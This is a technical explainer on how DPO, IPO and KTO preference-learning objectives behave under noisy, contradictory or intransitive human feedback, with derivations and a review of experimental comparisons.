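# How preference-learning objectives behave when human feedback is noisy, contradictory or intransitive

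## What do these objectives learn from, and what can be wrong with the feedback?

Preference learning is a late stage of a language model's training, in which developers adjust the model to human judgements of its answers. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model can then produce many fluent answers to the same question, but some of them are bad. To shift it towards the answers people want, developers collect judgements and turn them into a loss function, which computes a single number that training reduces.

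The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate model of what people like and then uses it to train the language model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate model, and according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) it has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) are variants. Their designers make formal claims about what happens when the judgements are wrong or conflict, and much of what they claim depends on details of the set-up that are easy to miss.

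### Policies and judgements

The model samples its response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the same prompt can lead to many responses. Theorists therefore describe the model as a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of preference learning, usually just after supervised fine-tuning, and it stays fixed while training changes the policy.

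Paired feedback is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Each record is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winner and the loser. Annotators sometimes rank a longer list, which is split into pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Unpaired feedback is a judgment of a single response, such as a thumbs-up from a user who never saw an alternative.

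DPO and IPO need pairs of responses in which one is preferred, while KTO needs only a verdict on a single response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, call such verdicts more abundant than preference pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect. They also ran KTO on paired datasets by marking every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable, which turned $n$ pairs into $2n$ examples. They call this assumption naive, and it does fail when both responses in a pair are excellent, because the loser is still marked as undesirable.

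*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes online methods, which gather new responses from the policy as it trains, from offline methods, which work from a dataset collected beforehand. DPO, IPO and KTO in their basic forms are offline, so no new judgements come in during training to correct errors in the dataset.

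### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, RLHF and DPO both rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

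A gap of 0 between two items' scores gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early application to neural networks, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates each player's chance of winning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, uses an equivalent form in which each item has a positive strength $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$.

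The model is restrictive because gaps add up, so any two comparisons among A, B and C fix the third. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, which under the model means people prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real people's preferences may not fit this pattern.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. DPO uses this property.

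### The reward objective and its solution

Once RLHF has a reward function, it looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference policy. Without that pull, training would push the policy into regions where the reward model has seen no data and its scores mean little.

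InstructGPT's developers tackled a version of this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses and scores them. On paper, though, the problem has an exact answer, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Put both terms under one average and divide by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise

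$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Define a candidate policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of this candidate, the quantity to minimise is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

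The optimal policy can depend heavily on $\beta$. For example, suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the middle response is the most likely although the last has the highest reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues (they used 0.5 for summarisation), the last response gets 99.99% of the probability, even though under Bradley–Terry only 73% of choices would favour it over the middle one. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn small errors in the reward into very large errors in the policy.

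### From that solution to DPO

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turn it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of each human choice written in terms of the policy alone. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

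$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where the average runs over the recorded pairs.

The policy's *implied reward* for a response is $h_\theta(x,y)$, the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for that response. (Rafailov and colleagues multiply it by $\beta$, which is only a convention.) The two policies are identical at the start of training, so all implied rewards are zero and each pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss.

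Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can take this form, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The substitution removes the separate reward model, but the objective still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which is where the $\sigma$ comes from.

For each pair, a gradient step on the loss pushes up the log-probability of the winner and pushes down that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\beta \times (\text{implied reward of loser} - \text{implied reward of winner}))$. The weight starts at one half. It approaches 0 for pairs that the policy already ranks as the label does and 1 for pairs that it ranks the other way, whether those pairs are difficult or mislabelled.

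IPO and KTO depart from this derivation at different points. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) links IPO to two criticisms of DPO by Azar and colleagues, who invented IPO: the implicit reward may lead to a poor policy for the actual preference probabilities, and the policy may collapse onto a single response. IPO targets the preference probabilities directly and uses a squared loss with its own regularisation strength, $\tau$. KTO does not use pairs and scores each labelled response against a shared baseline.

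### Four faults in the feedback

A *label flip* is a recorded preference that reverses the intended one. For example, an annotator means to choose the answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia over one that names Sydney, but clicks the wrong button. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label is flipped.

Flips differ from the randomness already in Bradley–Terry. In that model, people choose the lower-scoring response less often as the gap between the two responses grows, whereas a slip of the mouse is equally likely at any gap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* makes this point and assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers match the intended response anyway, so the flip rate is 5%, and every predicted preference stays between 5% and 95%. A constant flip rate also means that the gaps inferred from the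 labels no longer add up. Suppose the true gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 2, and 10% of labels flip. The recorded preference is then 80% for A over B and 80% for B over C. From those two figures Bradley–Terry predicts 94% for A over C, but the recorded preference will be 89%.

*Contradictory preferences* are opposite judgements of the same two responses, made by different people or by one person at different times. Suppose ten people compare a two-line answer with a two-page one, and seven sincerely prefer the short answer while three sincerely prefer the long one. Bradley–Terry fits this split exactly with a score gap of $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. But the same ten labels could come from ten people who all prefer the short answer, three of whom chose the long one by mistake. A developer would be right to discount the three labels if they were mistakes, but in the first case they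 are the views of three people. No loss function can distinguish the two cases from these labels alone.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward learning treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one common truth. Many developers also take a majority vote before training, so a seven-to-three split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Disagreement is too common to ignore. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, pairs of judges agreed 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% where one of the two sets was clearly worse.

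Preferences are *intransitive* when they form a cycle, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle needs at least three responses, and it can appear in pooled feedback even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry cannot represent this cycle because it gives each response a single reward, and A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each of these preferences holds 50% of the time, when the true figure is 67%.

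Papers often use "intransitive" for contradictory labels on a single pair, which confuses two different faults. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for example, prove a theorem about conflicting labels for a prompt with exactly two responses, and take it to show an advantage in handling "feedback intransitivity". A result about two responses gives no information about cycles. Once the data are frequencies, a pair has one majority direction or a tie, so it cannot form a cycle, even if the individual labels "A over B" and "B over A" could be called a cycle of length two. Either fault can occur without the other. A person who judges each of three pairs once can produce a cycle without contradicting herself, and a population split seven to three on every pair can still have a transitive majority order.

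*Unbalanced data* can consist entirely of correct labels. Suppose a chatbot's users leave 1,000 thumbs-down and 100 thumbs-up because annoyed people are more likely to rate a response than contented ones. Each rating is sincere, but the ten-to-one ratio reflects who chose to rate rather than how good the responses were. Ethayarajh and colleagues created the same ratio deliberately by discarding 90% of the desirable examples from a balanced dataset. Paired data cannot have this imbalance, since every pair has one winner and one loser, but it can over-represent certain responses. Halpern and colleagues discuss pools of responses with many near-identical paraphrases of one answer, and show that the number of copies can change the rewards that a Bradley–Terry model learns.

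### Four kinds of claim

Theorems about these objectives come in several kinds, which support quite different conclusions about a trained model.

Many results about these objectives describe the minimiser of the loss, which is the policy or reward that training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. For example, Halpern and colleagues show that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives in the comparison pool. The proof assumes known preference probabilities and a free choice of reward for each response. Such results help to assess whether an objective is sound in principle, but they do not show that a real network, with shared parameters and a limited number of updates, gets close to the minimiser. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves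 that when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting reward also depends on which responses the developers sampled for comparison.

Sample-size results describe how quickly error shrinks as the data grow. In a typical bound, error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a guarantee for a DPO-like algorithm that depends on how well the data cover the responses of a single good policy, rather than of every possible policy. The guarantee holds in the tabular setting, where each prompt and response has its own entry and, unlike in a language model, learning about one gives no information about another. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, come closer to practice by analysing DPO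 after a finite number of gradient steps. They show that under specific conditions the model correctly ranks unseen pairs with high probability. The value of any such bound depends on what the error is measured against. If flipped labels have moved the minimiser, more data of the same quality only brings the policy closer to the wrong minimiser.

A gradient claim describes which way a single update moves the probabilities from their current values. It applies to actual training more directly than a claim about the minimiser, but it is much weaker because it leaves open where the updates end. If the claim is about a ratio, it can also mislead about the current step, since the ratio can rise while both probabilities fall. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) reports that the DPO loss lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of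 the preferred one. Suppose both responses start at 0.10 under the reference policy, and training takes the preferred one to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.02. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.626. But the preferred response has become less likely, and the 0.10 of probability that the two responses lost has gone to responses that no one judged.

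Worst-case claims bound how badly a method can do across a class of situations, such as every possible population of users. The measure that matters most for human value is *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Average utility is the mean, over people, of how much each values the policy's responses. A distortion of 2 means that in the least favourable population, the method achieves half the best achievable average utility. Such a bound holds whoever the users are, but it doesn't describe how the method does for a typical population, and a method with a worse bound may well do better on the data a developer actually has.

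These kinds of claim are not interchangeable, though authors sometimes treat them as if they were. In their theorem on conflicting labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the policy minimising the DPO loss can favour the minority's response, while for KTO they show that one update moves the policy towards the majority's. From this they infer that KTO has "better worst-case outcomes", but the theorem does not bound KTO's worst case or show where its updates would eventually settle.

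## How does KTO learn from unpaired labels, and does it ignore wrong ones?

KTO's starting point is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built from experiments with monetary gambles. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as the money they already have. Let $d = z - z_0$ be the gap between an outcome $z$ and the reference point $z_0$. The value function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 is then

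$$v(d) = d^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(d) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss}.$$

The median values across their participants were $\alpha = 0.88$ for curvature and $\lambda = 2.25$ for loss aversion. An exponent below 1 means each extra dollar adds slightly less value than the one before, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. With these values, a loss of \$100 weighs as much as a gain of about \$251, so a person would refuse a coin toss that pays \$200 on heads and costs \$100 on tails.

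### From gambles to the KTO loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the money in prospect theory with the implied reward $h_\theta(x,y)$, so an outcome is better the more the policy has raised a response's probability above its probability under the reference policy. They leave out the theory's account of how people distort probabilities, because people who read a response don't see the probabilities of all the other possible responses.

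KTO also replaces the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent makes optimisation numerically unstable. One source of instability is that the slope of $d^{0.88}$ is infinite at zero, where every example sits when training begins. Like the power function, the logistic function is concave for gains and convex for losses, but it levels off at both ends. At a gain of 100, the slope of Tversky and Kahneman's curve is still 58% of its slope at a gain of 1, while for the logistic curve with $\beta = 0.1$ the figure is about 0.02%. This matters for noise because the flat ends, which come from a numerical convenience rather than from the psychology, give extreme examples almost no weight in KTO.

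The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the steepness of the value function, and a larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner. The term $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, whichever matches the label, and outside $v$ it only keeps the loss from going negative. Suppose both weights are 1, $\beta = 0.1$, the implied reward is 3 and the reference point is 1. A desirable label then has a value of $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$ and a loss of 0.45, down from 0.50 at the start of training.

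KTO replaces prospect theory's loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ with two weights, one for each label. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to outcomes below the reference point, but in KTO a desirable response keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its reward is below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave a better scheme to future work. Both weights default to 1, which removes loss aversion, and developers mostly change them to compensate for unbalanced data.

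### The reference point

KTO has no losing response to compare a response with, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge it against everything the model might have produced. Their reference point is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which is the KL divergence $z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It starts at zero and is never negative. If an update raises the reward of a desirable response only by moving the policy away from the reference policy in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss much, training has to raise the desirable response's reward by more than the average.

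Computing $z_0$ properly would require fresh samples from the policy at every step, which is slow. The standard implementation uses the examples already in the microbatch, the small group that a processor handles together. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_\theta(x_i, y_{i+1})\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

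If four mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 0.3, −0.5, 0.6 and 0, all four examples share the average, 0.1, as their reference point. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate, because many of them are in the dataset for being very good or very bad, and their rewards are unusually large.

The estimate is biased because responses to other prompts are not samples from the policy, and because setting negative averages to zero pushes it upwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend it by arguing that people's own reference points are also biased, towards what they have seen recently. They suggest fixing $z_0$ at zero when the reference policy has already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, since the estimate then soon approaches zero.

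Each update treats $z_0$ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. In the authors' words, "it exists purely to control the loss saturation". No update is therefore aimed at lowering the KL divergence, and a change in $z_0$ only moves examples along the logistic curve. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that KTO therefore does not explicitly optimise its own stated loss, which could in principle compromise convergence, though it grants that KTO can be effective in practice. If the updates do not optimise the stated loss, a proof about that loss's minimiser need not describe where they lead.

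### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider family that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[\,r_\theta(x,y')\,]\big)\Big] + C.$$

In this formula, $r_\theta$ is the implied reward multiplied by a positive factor, $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point, $v_{x,y}$ is a function that never decreases, $a_{x,y}$ is a non-zero coefficient and $C$ is a constant. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference policy. KTO fits this formula with $Q$ equal to the policy, $v(t) = \sigma(\beta t)$ and $a = -\lambda_y$.

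DPO also fits if the losing response is treated as part of the prompt. $Q$ then places all its probability on the losing response, the value function is $\log\sigma$, the coefficient is −1 and the positive factor is $\beta$. Substituting these gives the DPO loss exactly.

The family is broad, since its value functions need neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. It excludes losses that change with the model even when the policy and the reference policy are identical. Conditional supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on responses tagged as good or bad, is excluded for this reason. In the KTO paper's tests, DPO and an offline version of PPO with rewards of +1 and −1 did at least as well as two losses outside the family at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. DPO and KTO both belong to the family, but they treat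 suspicious labels differently because their value functions have different shapes.

### How hard each label pulls

Write $s = \beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)$ for the scaled reward of a response. With a desirable label, the loss on that example is $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(s))$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. The scaled reward changes with $h_\theta$ at the rate $\beta$, and the gradient of $h_\theta$ is just the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, because the reference policy is frozen and $z_0$ counts as a constant. Multiplying these gives

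$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with the minus sign for desirable labels and the plus sign for undesirable ones. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one.

Proposition 4.1 in the KTO paper follows. $1-\sigma(s)$ goes to zero as $s$ goes to plus infinity, and $\sigma(s)$ goes to zero as $s$ goes to minus infinity. In both cases the example's contribution to the gradient vanishes, provided the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ stays bounded. The decline is roughly exponential when $s$ is far from zero.

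DPO's weight on a pair is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the winner's implied reward and the loser's. The table compares this weight with KTO's. A negative value in the first column means the policy contradicts the label.

| Scaled agreement with the label | KTO factor | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
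| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The two objectives differ most on labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At −4, KTO's factor is 7% of its peak, while DPO's weight is almost twice its value at the start of training. A mislabelled pair can therefore keep nearly its maximum weight in DPO training, however clearly the rest of the data contradict it.

### Does a vanishing pull filter out noise?

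Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO can ignore wrong labels. Because human feedback is noisy, they reason, a response labelled desirable but with a very negative reward may be mislabelled, and KTO avoids fitting the noise by giving such responses little weight. They offer this as one explanation of why KTO matched or outperformed DPO in their experiments. Others have since repeated the conclusion as settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists noisy labels among the reasons to choose KTO and calls it "more robust than DPO to noise".

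The argument relies on a property that statisticians call *redescending*, meaning that an observation's influence falls to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that a flipped preference label's influence stays bounded under DPO but doesn't vanish, and that it is unbounded under IPO. They also state that no existing alignment method is redescending, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and three modified versions of DPO, not KTO. Their own method multiplies DPO's weight by a power of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. When the exponent is 1, the weight becomes $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is the same curve as KTO's.

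However, Fujisawa and colleagues measure influence at the best parameters for clean data, where the model's implied rewards already contradict the flipped labels. At the first training step, by contrast, every KTO example has a factor of 0.25, whether its label is right or wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor halves only once the implied reward is 17.6 below the reference point. If the reference point is zero, the response is by then about 45 million times less likely under the policy than under the reference policy.

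Such a fall is easier to reach in a long response, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A scaled reward of −4 means an implied reward of −40, which requires each token's probability to drop by an average of about 10% in a 400-token response and about 86% in a 20-token one. So the suppression depends partly on length, which has no bearing on whether the label is correct. The suppression may also be rare in practice, since Ethayarajh and colleagues report that rewards tend to be much smaller in KTO than in DPO, which is why they recommend a learning rate two to ten times as high.

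When the factor does shrink, it shrinks for correct labels too. Suppose most of the feedback on a coding assistant favours short replies, but a few users who asked for a tutorial correctly mark a long reply as desirable. As the policy learns to make long replies less likely, those few labels lose weight just as mistaken ones would. The factor depends on how the policy currently scores the response, not on whether the label is correct, so if the policy goes wrong early, the labels that could correct it lose weight.

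Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO might ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit complex data. They suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs (passes through the data). A lower $\beta$ does make KTO learn more from hard examples. For an implied reward 40 below the reference point, cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor from 7% of its peak to 96%. But it raises the factor equally for flipped labels with the same reward, so the remedy for underfitting also removes the protection against noise. More epochs don't separate hard examples from mislabelled ones either, because both get the same additional updates.

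### What KTO's symmetry does guarantee

A better argument for KTO's robustness to random flips is that correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so KTO doesn't need to ignore the wrong ones. Suppose 100 people rate the same good response, and 80 press thumbs-up while 20 press thumbs-down by mistake. The curve $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ is symmetric, so at any given moment the right and wrong labels have the same factor, which is 0.018 at a scaled reward of 4. The 20 wrong labels therefore cancel 20 of the correct ones, and the net pull is 60% of what it would be if nobody had made a mistake.

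When the same 80/20 split comes as comparisons of two responses, DPO gives the correct labels less weight and the wrong ones more as its margin grows, until they balance at a scaled margin of $\log(80/20) \approx 1.39$. The wrong labels stop the policy from moving past that point, whereas with KTO they only slow it down.

This holds generally if the two class weights are equal and each label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. A flip reverses the sign of an example's gradient and leaves its size alone. The estimate of $z_0$ doesn't use the labels, so flips have no direct effect on it. At any given policy, the expected gradient with flipped labels is therefore

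$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(-g) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the expected gradient with clean labels. At a flip rate of 20%, the gradient keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Proposition 4.1 supports nothing comparable: the flip rate does not appear in it, and it puts no bound on how far flips can move the final policy.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for pairs. If a loss is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(t) + \ell(-t)$ is the same for every $t$, randomly flipping preference labels does not change its minimiser. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{t})$ is symmetric, while DPO's logistic loss is not. With equal weights, KTO's losses for the two possible labels of a response are $1-\sigma(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$, which always add up to 1.

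The guarantee concerns the average over many labels, and in a finite dataset, more flips weaken the signal while the randomness stays the same. It also holds only if flips are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of raters like a response, but 30% of those who like it press the wrong button while nobody who dislikes it does. Only 42% of the recorded labels are then positive, so KTO makes the response less likely. Nishimori and colleagues can handle some uneven noise because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the label, which averages out the two flip rates. KTO has no pairs to swap, so that part of their proof does not apply to it.

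Nishimori and colleagues note that symmetric losses can recover the ranking of responses but not the size of their rewards. KTO likewise makes a response more likely whether 51% or 99% of raters approve of it, and the balance of labels affects only how strongly it does so.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss directly by training Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's responses against reference responses. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgements, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% with no added flips to 55.5% with 40%, and the sigmoid loss fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid loss from 85.8% to 82.1%. The sigmoid loss was ahead even with no added flips,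 though both datasets may already contain errors. These results are good evidence that the shape of the curve helps, but they are indirect evidence about KTO, which the experiments did not include and which uses single labels and a moving reference point.

### The 2024 experiments

The KTO paper's experiments compare the objectives on ordinary datasets, without deliberately flipping labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then judged each model's responses against those that would have been the targets for supervised fine-tuning.

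After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Noise may explain little of the Llama result, because DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced much longer responses that rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO's responses stayed roughly the same length.

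The largest gap came from a different set-up, in which a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, was trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. It was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Parts of KTO were also changed to see which ones mattered.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
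| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 45.0 | 51.8 |

KTO's lead over DPO was much smaller on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 58.6% against 58.2%. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, it scored lower than DPO, by 31.2 to 36.5. When KTO was trained on one response per prompt, it still beat DPO on GSM8K by ten points with half the data, which shows that it does not need both responses in a pair.

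The concave version is the most informative about noise. It replaces $\sigma$ with $\log \sigma$, as in DPO, so strongly contradicted labels keep their full weight in training. That change alone lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, which removed most or all of KTO's advantage over DPO. The result fits the noise explanation and others equally well, because the change also alters the weights of correctly labeled examples and nobody knows which labels in UltraFeedback are wrong.

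The linear version, called risk-neutral, gives every example the same weight however extreme its reward. A linear loss is also symmetric, so random label flips should slow learning without changing its average direction. But symmetry isn't enough to make a loss work well. The linear version's BBH score fell to 6.1%, and Nishimori and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained reward models to compare handwritten digits. With clean labels, a linear loss reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the sigmoid loss.

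The results for different values of $\beta$ do not favour the explanation that KTO did well because it suppressed bad labels. If that were the reason, weakening the suppression by reducing $\beta$ should have lowered scores. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 lowered the BBH score by 2.8 points but slightly raised the GSM8K score, and strengthening the suppression by raising $\beta$ to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score by 8.5 points. These are weak tests, since $\beta$ also affects how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

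### Later comparisons

More recent evidence suggests that KTO's advantage is much smaller. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code, data and optimiser settings for every preference objective, and tested them on GSM8K.

| Model size | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.97 | 33.81 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.08 | 51.15 |
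| 3 billion | 14.44 | 15.31 |
| 7 billion | 83.85 | 80.21 |

The scores at 3 billion parameters are low because the models often gave answers in the wrong format. KTO was slightly ahead at two sizes and behind at the other two, and every gap was much smaller than the 13.5-point gap from 2024. Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives, including KTO and IPO, at 1.5 billion parameters with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons.

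Li's study may understate what KTO can do. Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate. The training pairs were the models' own attempts at mathematics problems, which have definite answers and little room for the human disagreement that should favour KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the data contain little noise, but they don't say how much noise it takes for KTO to overtake it. Finding out would require training both objectives on the same data at several known flip rates, with the learning rate tuned separately for each objective.

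## What do DPO, IPO and KTO do when people disagree about the same pair?

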